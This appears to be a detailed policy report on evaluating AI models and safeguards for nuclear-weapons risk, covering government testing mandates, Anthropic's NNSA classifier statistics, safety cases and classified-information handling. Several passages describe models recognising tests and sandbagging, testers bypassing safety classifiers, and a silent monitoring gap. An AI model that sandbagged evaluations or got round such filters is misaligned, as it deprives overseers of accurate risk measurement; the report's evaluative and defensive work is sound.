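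xAI, which makes the Grok models, decided not to test at all. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and infers a low risk from the strength of existing controls against proliferation. Such controls do stop most people, but the argument would apply equally to any model, however capable, so it can't show whether Grok 4 helps with design work. xAI had also found that Grok 4's biology significantly exceeded human expert baselines, which should have made it more curious about other technical fields.

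The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the industry's joint body, explains that companies find it difficult to test models for nuclear risks because, without realistic information about threats, they struggle to work out how harm could occur, design tests for it and set thresholds. The Forum held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025 and avoided the secrecy around weapon design by studying theft of nuclear material and sabotage of facilities instead. It may now develop shared tests that need no sensitive or classified information.

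Such tests would be useful, but a good result would not show whether a model could help with weapon design, and a company could easily present it as evidence that its model poses no nuclear risk at all. The Forum also suggests that strengthening nuclear facilities may be a better focus than what AI models can do. This suggestion would suit its members, but it follows from the experts' view that material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The argument is weaker for a state that already has material.

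### Whether the US government must test

In October 2024 President Biden gave the Energy Department the lead on nuclear testing of AI. The text of his memorandum, known as NSM-25 and hosted by the American Presidency Project, divided the work between departments. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would lead unclassified tests on subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry, but not nuclear risk. The Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, had three tasks:

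- Within 120 days, it was to seek to develop the capability for rapid testing, classified and unclassified, with automated tests, a way for human red teamers to question models, and the use of Restricted Data and secret threat information.
- Within 180 days, it was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, each no more than 30 days after NNSA received the model. These were to cover the model as it stood and, where appropriate, a version with fine-tuning (further training) or other changes that might improve its performance.
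- Within 270 days, and every year afterwards, it was to send the President its findings, any recommendation for corrective action, and a statement on whether its testing methods were adequate.

This design was sound because fine-tuning can expose abilities that ordinary questions miss, and the statement on methods would have required the testers to disclose what they couldn't measure. But companies were free to refuse, and Biden's memorandum did not require a public version of the yearly report.

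President Trump revoked NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of the new memorandum doesn't order anyone to test commercial models for nuclear risk. It calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, and for partnerships to protect American AI technology, which may include joint red-team exercises with willing companies. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, could order testing for nuclear risk. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), criticises NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint is obviously related to testing for nuclear risk, so the testing mandate may have been revoked simply because it was in the same document.

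NNSA can still test models, because the new memorandum leaves agencies' legal authority intact. But the 30-day limit and the yearly report no longer have any public basis. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on hacking tests does not replace them, though the law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks similar arrangements could emerge for nuclear and other weapons.

There is also no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has taken over the work. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments, but testers may need such environments for hacking tests as much as for weapons tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card describes a CAISI exercise on biology, and its Opus 5 system card lists UK AISI's work on hacking and on the model's own behaviour. A company that cites an agreement with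 either institute as evidence of nuclear safety should be able to name a test of its model's nuclear weapons knowledge that the institute ran.

### What a negative result shows

If NNSA announced that Claude had given no dangerous answers, the result would be inconclusive, Heidy Khlaaf argued in the WIRED article. If Claude's training data included no sensitive nuclear material, she reasoned, the model probably had nothing to reveal, so the result wouldn't show that the testers' prompts were comprehensive.

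Her argument is correct. If a test finds no dangerous knowledge, the model may lack that knowledge or the prompts may have been poor, and only the first would support the company's claim about that model.

A control experiment could help show whether a model that reveals nothing lacks the knowledge or whether the testers failed to draw it out. The company would train a copy of the model on 20 invented facts about a harmless industrial process, as obscure as the information that worries NNSA. The testers would know the general subject but not the facts, and would question the copy with their usual methods. If they recovered 18 of the 20, finding nothing in the original model would probably mean that it lacked the knowledge, but if they recovered only five, finding nothing would be very weak evidence. Using harmless facts avoids training a model on real nuclear secrets.

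Testers can estimate how many worrying answers they missed by working in two teams that don't consult each other. Suppose one team finds 12 worrying answers, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, much as ecologists do to estimate animal populations, gives an estimated total of 15. The teams have found 14 different answers, so they have probably missed about one. If only two answers overlapped, the estimate would be 60, of which the teams would have found only 20. Specialists from the same laboratory tend to think of the same questions, which would make their coverage look better than it is. When a model gives no worrying answers, there is nothing to count, so the teams would have to try this on the copy with invented facts.

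Another comparison would test Oliver Stephenson's suggestion that a model could help combine scattered public research. The testers would give the model the same tasks twice, first from memory and then with a search tool and a library of public papers. If the model failed from memory but succeeded with the papers, gaps in its training data would offer little protection, because a user could supply the papers too. If it failed both times, it probably couldn't yet do what Stephenson describes, provided the testers had drawn out its full abilities.

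Small samples also weaken a negative result. None of OpenAI's 42 conversations kept a High rating. Even if they were a random sample of what attackers would try, a true rate of about 7% would still produce no High ratings one time in twenty. Attackers choose their questions deliberately, and a patient attacker can ask thousands.

#### Weak elicitation

Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Poor prompts, missing tools or too little time can make a model look less capable than it is. The o1 card describes a test in which OpenAI gave several models the same web-browsing software and asked them to order DNA from a supplier. The older GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller o1-mini succeeded 100% of the time, while o1 never succeeded. It seems more likely that o1 refused the task or was poorly suited to the software than that it was unable to fill in an order.

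For its biology tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the model search and research tools, let it reason at length, and rewrote prompts after studying its failures. But in the Opus 5 card, the company still calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". This is a particular problem for nuclear tests, because weapons specialists may have little experience with language models, and the company's engineers may lack the clearance to join them. A reviewer should ask whether any of the testers knew both nuclear weapons and how to get the most out of a model.

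A test with mediocre prompts is realistic for a lone user with only an afternoon to spend, who would face the same difficulty as the testers. But a group with months to spend would improve its methods, and could copy techniques that other users have published since the test.

#### Models that recognise a test

A long series of questions about nuclear weapons doesn't look like ordinary use. A model that recognises it as a test may refuse more often or give deliberately weak answers, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for test recognition and sandbagging in Opus 4.5, and in some experiments suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test.

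Outside testers without access to the model's internals can still check whether it is underperforming. They can mix the sensitive questions into ordinary engineering work and see whether the scores change. With the company's help, they can also train a copy of the model on a few worked answers. If the copy's score rises by much more than those answers could account for, the model was probably underperforming before.

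### When a result expires

Both models named in public accounts of NNSA's work date from 2024. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 mentions the partnership but not whether NNSA tested that model before its release. By July 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 5, which is so much more capable than the 2024 models that even an excellent result for them would be no evidence about it.

Repeating a full expert test for every release would be slow and expensive. Anthropic's biology work suggests a compromise. The company gave Opus 5 only automated tests, without expert red teaming or uplift trials, because it judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. This can work if the stronger model has had the full test and the automated scores track the dangerous ability. The scores may not track it. Opus 5 did far worse in the protein project than its test scores had suggested, and another model's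 scores could understate its ability. For nuclear weapons, the company would first need a full test of its strongest model.

A test result can also become outdated even if the company doesn't release a new model. The company may add a search tool, let the model work for a day instead of an hour, or train it further on physics and engineering. The reviewer and the company should agree which changes will require a new test. They should also set a date to repeat the test even if nothing changes, because users will keep finding better ways to use the same model. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements already provide for assessment after release, and a nuclear reviewer should ask for the same right.

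## Testing whether the filters work

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA is the best-documented filter of its kind, but the public evidence consists of three percentages from a small test and a few paragraphs about early use. A reviewer can use some arithmetic to work out how much the percentages prove and which further tests to ask for.

### How Anthropic built and checked the classifier

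Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned NNSA's risk indicators into a classifier, which the company compares to a spam filter. It labels conversations as they happen and distinguishes worrying questions about weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Anthropic generated hundreds of harmful and benign synthetic test prompts from NNSA's examples, so that neither side had to hand over secrets or users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

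NNSA's involvement was valuable because its staff may recognize the danger in a question that looks harmless to anyone else. But they apparently saw the classifier's answers when they checked the labels, and people who see a proposed answer tend to agree with it. A stricter check would have two specialists label every prompt separately, without seeing the classifier's output. How often they disagreed would also matter. If they disagreed about one prompt in twenty, a classifier's score of 98% would be weak evidence that it was better than one that scored 95%.

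The indicators also limit what the test can find. If NNSA left out subjects that were too secret to share, Anthropic could not have written prompts about them, and a high score would not be evidence of how the classifier handles them. NNSA could test these subjects by running its own prompts through a copy of the classifier on a secure computer and telling Anthropic how many it missed.

### What the three percentages mean

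In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, labelled the other 5.2% as benign, and produced no false positives. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios first reported the error the wrong way round, as benign conversations labelled harmful, and had to correct its story. The distinction matters because a missed harmful prompt lets a would-be proliferator through, while a false positive casts suspicion on a student or an engineer.

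Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but it can be estimated from the percentages. There were no false positives, so every wrong label was a missed harmful prompt. These misses were 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. A set of 316 prompts, with 231 harmful, 85 benign and 12 misses, would match all three percentages and FedScoop's count. This is only one possible reconstruction. A set of 342 prompts, with 250 harmful and 13 misses, would also fit and would lead to much the same conclusions.

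Accuracy, the figure in most of the headlines, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate on this test, and one that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate on real traffic, where almost everyone is innocent. Reviewers should compare filters by their detection and false-positive rates instead.

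Anthropic took the absence of false positives to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. On the reconstructed numbers, the test used 85 benign prompts, which is too few to support that. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3.5% would still flag none of the 85 about one time in twenty, so the result rules out only rates above roughly 3.5% at 95% confidence. When no benign prompt is flagged, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives to show that the rate is below 0.1%. With 12 misses in 231 prompts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, even if the prompts were a fair sample of what attackers ask.

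A false-positive rate of 3.5% may sound harmless, but it would swamp the people reading the flags. Suppose users hold a million conversations about nuclear subjects and ten of them come from people who want a weapon. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would catch nine or ten. The number of innocent conversations it flagged alongside them would depend on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Real cases among all flags |
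|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 1 in about 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in about 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

Zero false positives in 85 prompts is consistent with every rate in the table. If staff spent two minutes on each flag, finding the nine or ten real cases would take almost 1,200 hours at the highest rate and less than a morning at the lowest. The classifier's practical value therefore depends mostly on its false-positive rate, which Anthropic's test was too small to measure.

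Showing that the false-positive rate is as low as 0.001% would take about 300,000 benign conversations. Specialists could not write and label nearly that many, so the conversations would have to come from real traffic. The company can measure what share of flags are correct by having people read a random sample of flagged conversations. Reading a sample of unflagged conversations would reveal few misses, if any, because real cases are so rare that even 10,000 conversations would probably contain none. Testers therefore have to plant worrying conversations to measure how many the filters catch.

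### Why the test prompts should be new

Anthropic used NNSA's comments on the test results to refine the classifier, then tested it again. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts to "train and test" it. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether the final percentages come from prompts that weren't used in the refinement. If the same prompts were used for both, the percentages can't show whether the classifier learned to recognize misuse in general or only to classify those prompts correctly.

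The solution is a held-out test, which uses material the developers have never seen. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, advises developers to avoid overlap between training data and capability-test data, and to measure any overlap that remains. The same reasoning applies to filters.

Even new prompts may be too similar to one another. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic generated its 85 benign prompts from eight examples. It would then have tested about ten versions each of eight kinds of conversation. Getting all eight kinds right would still be consistent with a classifier that fails on up to 31% of the kinds of innocent conversation people have. A reviewer should ask how many examples Anthropic really used, because that number may matter more than the total number of prompts.

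For a better test, Anthropic would first stop changing the classifier. NNSA specialists who had not worked on the indicators would then write and label new prompts, including innocent ones that look suspicious, such as reactor homework and questions about arms control history. Anthropic would run the test once and publish the counts. If it later used the mistakes to improve the classifier, the next test would need another new set. This would take a lot of the specialists' time, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the harmful prompts and difficult benign ones, and to use ordinary traffic for the rest.

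### What happened in real use

In early use, the classifier made a kind of mistake that the test had missed. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. Hierarchical summarization, which reviews flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. Anthropic said that actual traffic had proved "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts.

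The second step, summarization, may be essential. If it cleared 99 of every 100 false flags, the 1,000 in the middle row of the table would fall to 10. But if it also mistakenly cleared one in ten of the real cases that the first step flagged, the overall detection rate would drop from 94.8% to about 85%. Anthropic published no error rates for summarization, so the 94.8% describes only the first step.

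Anthropic also reported an accidental test. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than another run of the synthetic prompts because the red teamers wrote their prompts for a different purpose. However, they weren't trying to get past a filter they didn't know about, so the episode shows only that the classifier can catch fairly open attempts. Anthropic did not give the number of prompts or mention any misses.

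The company concluded from this experience that the classifier works effectively outside the test environment. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the classifier has caught some worrying prompts in live traffic and that a second step can correct at least one kind of false alarm.

Anthropic did not say what percentage of Claude traffic the classifier covered. The method of choosing that traffic matters as much as the percentage. Suppose the figure was 10%. If Anthropic picked conversations at random, someone who held 50 worrying conversations would have about five of them checked, and the classifier would very probably flag at least one. If it picked accounts at random, the same person would have a 90% chance of having none of them checked.

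Accounts also differ on what the classifier does. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) says Anthropic is developing a way to block worrying nuclear conversations, while Anthropic's announcement refers to monitoring. A filter meant to block answers has to check every conversation, because a user could get an answer in any it skips, whereas one that only monitors can check a sample and still catch a persistent user.

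### Testing against determined attackers

Outsiders have bypassed the safeguards on commercial models, so a reviewer should assume that a weapons team would try to do the same. The checks Anthropic has described for its nuclear classifier don't measure how well it would withstand such attempts. NNSA confirmed that the classifier sorts prompts correctly, which is necessary, but a classifier can sort ordinary prompts correctly and still miss those written by someone who has studied how to evade it.

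Anthropic's other classifiers have been through much harder tests. Anthropic reports that CAISI and UK AISI found weaknesses in its Constitutional Classifiers, some of which let testers bypass the filters entirely. The company patched some of these. In one case it restructured its safeguards, because patching against the single attack would not have stopped related ones. The company and the testers were in touch every day during critical phases.

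Neither institute is known to have attacked the nuclear classifier, so these results don't show how it would perform, but they do show what a serious test involves. The government testers knew how the defences worked, could see the classifiers' scores while they attacked, and came back after each repair. They kept finding weaknesses in a system that Anthropic had put a great deal of effort into. A single round of testing with less access would justify less confidence in a nuclear classifier, even if it found no weaknesses.

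Most attackers would know less about the system than these testers did, so the test is conservative, provided the reviewer doesn't assume that an ordinary user could repeat an insider's successful attack. NIST recommends comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker, and making the task easier for the testers where they fall short. To match the trained group described earlier, a team testing safeguards against nuclear misuse would need both physicists and people experienced in breaking AI defences, with weeks to work. NIST also recommends choosing testers partly for their independence from the developer and for having no incentive to fail, and suggests waiving the terms of service so that they can work without legal risk.

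The team also needs a definite goal, because "get something dangerous" leaves room for argument about whether an answer counted. It is better to set tasks that the unprotected model can do, and grade the protected product's answers by how close they come in usefulness to the unprotected model's, so that partial answers can count for something. If the unprotected model can't do any of the tasks, the team should test the filters on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, or wait for a more capable model.

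### From test results to a safety case

A test result becomes useful for a decision only when someone connects it to the claim. In UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute proposes five steps for doing this:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the rest effective over time.
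3. Gather evidence that they work, with outside parties either collecting it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Write a justification that combines the evidence with the plan, and decide whether it is sufficient.

UK AISI also sees value in letting outsiders criticise the justification and in publishing a redacted version. Anthropic and NNSA have published part of the third step, but not a full justification for the nuclear classifier. The principles don't cover theft of the model, so a claim that includes people who steal the model needs separate evidence about security.

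The fifth step produces something close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries write them for hazardous systems. A safety case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims that people can test, so a critic can see which one fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a stated limit.

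One test measures safeguards by how long it takes to get past them. Experts first write harmful requests that represent what a real attacker would need. Testers then try to get answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how many requests each tester has had fulfilled after each hour. An answer scores one if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's and zero if it is no help. Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team determines.

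The developer then compares this effort with what the attacker would gain. Suppose a group designing a weapon needs 50 answers and each would save it 20 hours of research, or 1,000 hours in all. If the testers need 40 hours to obtain each answer, the group would spend 2,000 hours, twice as long as the research itself would take. But if the testers find one technique after 200 hours that works on every request, and each answer then takes an hour, the group would spend only 250 hours, 750 fewer than the research would take. So the average time per answer in a short test can be very misleading, and the reviewer should check whether the second and tenth answers came much faster than the first.

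In the last stage, Clymer and colleagues combine these times with experts' estimates of how long people would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. They use these to estimate the expected harm without the assistant, with the unprotected assistant, and with the protected one. For nuclear weapons, hardly any non-state actors have made a serious attempt, so the experts would have little to base their estimates on. The last stage is therefore the weakest part of a nuclear safety case, and the measured hours are more reliable than the estimate of harm.

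The last stage is therefore the weakest part of a nuclear safety case, and the measured hours are more reliable than the estimate of harm.

The example would need another change. Clymer and colleagues assume that the only people the assistant could dangerously help are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. For nuclear weapons these are the people least able to use the help. A nuclear version would have to replace them with a trained group and recruit stronger testers to match. With that change, most of the smaller claims carry over, and each can be compared with what Anthropic has made public:

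| Claim that the safety case needs | Public evidence for the nuclear classifier |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | NNSA supplied examples; Anthropic does not explain how NNSA chose them |
| The tested safeguards are at least as weak as those in the product | Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts and ran it on a share of traffic |
| The testers are at least as capable as the attackers | None; the published tests did not set out to evade the classifier |
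| Bans and other responses work as well as assumed | None specific to nuclear misuse |
| The company will repair weaknesses before the risk passes the limit | None specific to nuclear misuse |

Anthropic may have better evidence but be unable to publish it. A safety case would still be useful, because the company could show the complete argument to a cleared reviewer and tell the public which claims the reviewer accepted.

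### What to ask after launch

Safeguards can get weaker while the product stays the same, because more people attack them and share what they learn. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep looking for weaknesses after release and that the developer act before the estimated risk reaches the limit. In their illustration, the developer has a month to make repairs, so it has to show both that the product is safe today and that the risk would stay below the limit for the next month if the safeguards suddenly failed.

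#### Which products the filter covers

NIST advises developers to monitor every channel through which people reach a model and to record how well the monitoring works on each. Anthropic's experience shows why. A setting meant for internal use switched off its biological classifiers on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, and The Next Web reports that the same setting switched off the logging. Flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, so Anthropic could not learn from its monitoring that the blocking had stopped.

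Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the affected platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. The review was possible only because the company still had the raw transcripts, and it relied on another AI filter, which could also make mistakes. A reviewer should ask whether the same setting affected the nuclear classifier, and should send a harmless test prompt through every product to confirm that the classifier responds and the system records it.

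Some gaps in the filters are deliberate. Anthropic exempts certain users from the classifiers in its ASL-3 protections after checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. A nuclear laboratory could have good reasons for wanting a similar exemption. The reviewer needs a list of exempt users that gives the reasons for each exemption and the monitoring that still applies.

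#### What follows a flag

Someone has to read the flag, understand it and act. The reviewer should ask how long this usually takes, what share of flags a person reads, and whether that person knows enough about nuclear weapons to recognise a serious case. Anthropic appears to be hiring such people. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Job advertisements show only that the company intends to hire, so the reviewer should also ask how many analysts are now at work and how many flags each one handles.

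The company should also have decided in advance when to warn a user, close an account or tell the authorities. NIST suggests assigning clear responsibilities and practising the response to urgent cases. A drill with a planted nuclear conversation would test the classifier, the summarization step and the staff together, and would measure the time from the first worrying message to a decision.

Anthropic acts on some of the misuse it finds. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked people who were using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, are evidence that the company has a working process for responding to misuse. Someone checking the nuclear safeguards would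 still need to see how that process handles activity flagged as possible nuclear misuse.

#### When to test again

Filters need retest triggers of their own, as capability tests do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives two kinds of reason to test again: a change in access, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, and outside developments, such as new software for AI agents or newly discovered ways round safeguards. For a nuclear classifier, the list should also include:

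- a new version of Claude, because its answers may look different from those on which Anthropic tuned the classifier
- any change to the classifier, its flagging threshold or the summarization step
- new or revised indicators from NNSA
- a sudden rise or fall in the number of flags
- a successful bypass of another classifier built in a similar way

For its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new bypasses, and rewards people who report them. Both are good sources of triggers. A bounty works less well for nuclear weapons, because most bounty hunters couldn't tell whether an answer was dangerous and the company couldn't safely tell them. The company could instead offer the reward for getting past the filter on harmless stand-in questions.

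#### Open-weight models

These checks after launch are of little use for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because the developer can't fix a weakness in those copies or withdraw them. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to assistants that people use through a developer's service. They don't consider the argument that open-weight models could offset the danger they pose by making society more resilient.

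The reviewer should therefore do the testing before release, with testers who have the model's parameters and are free to retrain it. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the expected real-world risk, because attackers may keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. The margin should be wider for an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. A cloud company that hosts the model can still run a nuclear classifier on its service, and the reviewer can test that service like any other product. A good result would apply only to people who use the model through that service.

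## Working with classified information

Thorough tests of safeguards against nuclear misuse need questions that only people with access to classified information can write, and some of the answers may be classified too. Before writing any questions, the reviewer has to know what information US law treats as classified, who may see it, which computers may hold it and how much of the results can be published.

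### What the law makes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

Read literally, this covers much of what engineering students are taught. The Energy Department narrows it in its classification rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Officials may classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national defence and security, and they may not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need. They presume that basic science and most civilian reactor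 technology are unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are classified.

Most classified US information is secret because an official decided to classify it. Restricted Data needs no such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides otherwise. Neither a leak nor the passage of time automatically declassifies it.

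The rules are less clear about information that private individuals produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it, in writing, and the department must then announce the decision without giving details. If a company's own tester gets a worrying answer from a model, it is unclear whether the answer becomes Restricted Data immediately or only after one of these officials classifies it. The safe course is to treat it as secret immediately, because the rules require people to protect anything that may contain Restricted Data until an authorised person has reviewed it.

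Officials can also classify combinations of unclassified facts, either a statement that joins them in a revealing way or a large collection whose selection or completeness adds enough value. This rule reflects a concern similar to Oliver Stephenson's, that a model could assemble scattered public research. The test itself can raise the same problem, because 300 individually harmless questions may together show which problems the experts consider hardest.

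### The Progressive case

The best-known dispute over the doctrine came in 1979, when the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a US magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public sources. The government conceded that some of the material was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time.

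In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge, Robert Warren (1979), sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he thought that recognising the relevant facts had taken real expertise. In effect, he decided the case on uplift to a state, because the article might let a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not regard the article as a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires large industry and many scientists.

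Warren acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no US court had restrained a publication in this way before. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war. He offered the parties a panel of mediators, but they did not settle, and he issued the injunction. That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

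No appeals court ever ruled on the doctrine, and Warren's decision came at a preliminary stage and does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. If so, the government could block the release of a dangerous model more easily than it could stop a reviewer from publishing a report about it.

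### When a model produces the secret

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, applies the doctrine to AI. They think that a developer whose model explains how to build a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the explanation from public sources. They add that if anyone can retrieve the information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be secret from the moment training put it there. If a developer can stop the model from disclosing the information, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

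This argument is open to challenge. The Act punishes disclosure only if the person disclosing the data intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it or help a foreign nation. A company whose filter failed once could argue that it had no such reason. Zhang and Henderson respond that Warren inferred the magazine's reason to believe from the article's contents, and that a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could count against it. If so, a company that tests its models and publishes its concerns is in a worse legal position than one that does neither. Their distinction between weights and outputs also depends on how well the filters work, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. No court has settled these questions.

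A reviewer can work without knowing whether a chatbot's answer is correct, but it needs an arrangement with the Energy Department for handling answers that may be secret. Under that arrangement, testers who get such an answer should stop, isolate the computer and call a named official. They should not forward the answer to a weapons expert for an opinion. Federal regulations in the eCFR bar anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or classification of suspected secrets in open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the original text. A cleared expert would probably have to treat a chatbot's answer the same way, so a private reviewer can't get it graded informally.

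Large companies can ask officials privately where the limits are. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process, because smaller developers will eventually build models that raise the same problem.

### Information that is controlled but not classified

The government also restricts some nuclear information that is not classified, including Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) (Department of Defense, 2020). UCNI is government information, such as details of security at nuclear sites, whose release could make theft, sabotage or illegal weapons production significantly more likely. People need an official reason to see it, but they don't need a security clearance. A government partner could therefore share it with a company's engineers under an agreement, though the company could not publish it.

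| Category | What it covers | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Weapon design, production of nuclear material, and its use for energy | Testers need clearances and approved computers |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | Still classified, despite the name |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Other countries' nuclear programmes | May be necessary for judging a claim about uplift to a state |
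| National Security Information | Other secrets, which officials classify under an executive order | May include intelligence about terrorist groups |
| UCNI | Sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear sites, materials and weapons | Testers need an official reason to see it, but no clearance |

These rules could change during a long review. In 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* added conditional expiry dates to many regulations, including those on classification and on private access to Restricted Data. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew that version but kept a matching proposal pending, with no decision date. Restricted Data would remain secret under the Act even if the regulations expired, but the procedures for reviewing a report might lapse. An agreement should therefore spell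 out the procedures it relies on.

### The steps of a classified review

Before testing begins, the government partner needs legal authority to run the test, and the company has to consent, because no public law obliges it to hand over a model for nuclear testing. A written agreement should settle who may keep the weights and the transcripts, what happens if testers find something serious, and who decides what to publish. A private reviewer also needs a government sponsor or contract. The Code of Federal Regulations provides for private permits to see some Restricted Data, but these exclude weapon design and everything classified Top Secret. This is one reason to consider federally funded research centers for the work.

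Both the government and the company then need people with security clearances. The Energy Department normally requires its Q clearance for access to Secret Restricted Data, along with training and an official need for the information. The clearance can take months to obtain. The government supplies the weapons specialists, and the company should supply at least one engineer who knows how to get the model to perform at its best. The team also needs a derivative classifier, a trained person who applies the department's guides to decide whether a document is classified. Contractors can do this job, but only in their own field.

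If the company's engineer has a security clearance and learns that the filter misses a classified subject, she can't tell the uncleared colleagues who maintain the filter. The government would have to write a version of the finding that they are allowed to read, and the agreement should set a deadline for this.

The test has to run on computers the government has approved for the classified information involved. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* tells staff to use only approved classified networks or stand-alone machines, even for potentially classified information.

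Next the company brings in the weights, which are among its most valuable property. It can encrypt them, carry them in on a drive and give the decryption key only to named people. Both sides should compare the file's digital fingerprint before and after the transfer. The company should expect to lose the drive, since equipment that has been inside a classified system may never come out. It also has to bring the filters and any tools that customers use. If part of the product works only on the company's servers, the copy inside may be weaker or stronger than the product customers use, and the testers should record the difference.

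No output, not even a score, should leave a classified computer automatically. At Sandia National Laboratories, staff protect such output at the highest classification level it might contain until a derivative classifier has reviewed it. Reviewing 5,000 transcripts would take a long time, so it is easier to agree beforehand on a short form, with a few numbers and fixed phrases, that the classifier can check in an afternoon.

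The last step is a classification review of the report. The Office of Classification or an authorised Energy Department official must review anything that may contain Restricted Data before publication. If existing guides don't cover a point, the eCFR rules give the office 30 days to look for an applicable guide and 90 days to report a new decision. Meanwhile, everyone must treat the document as at least Secret. If publication is important, authors should put the classified information in a separate addendum.

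The reviewer has some protection against excessive secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, so they cannot classify a bad test result merely because it reflects poorly on NNSA or the company. Anyone with access to the information can challenge its classification without retribution. The agency must respond within 60 days, and the challenger can appeal if it has not responded after 180. Several newer versions of the model may exist by then, so the reviewer should get the form of the public summary approved before testing starts.

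### NNSA's new cloud

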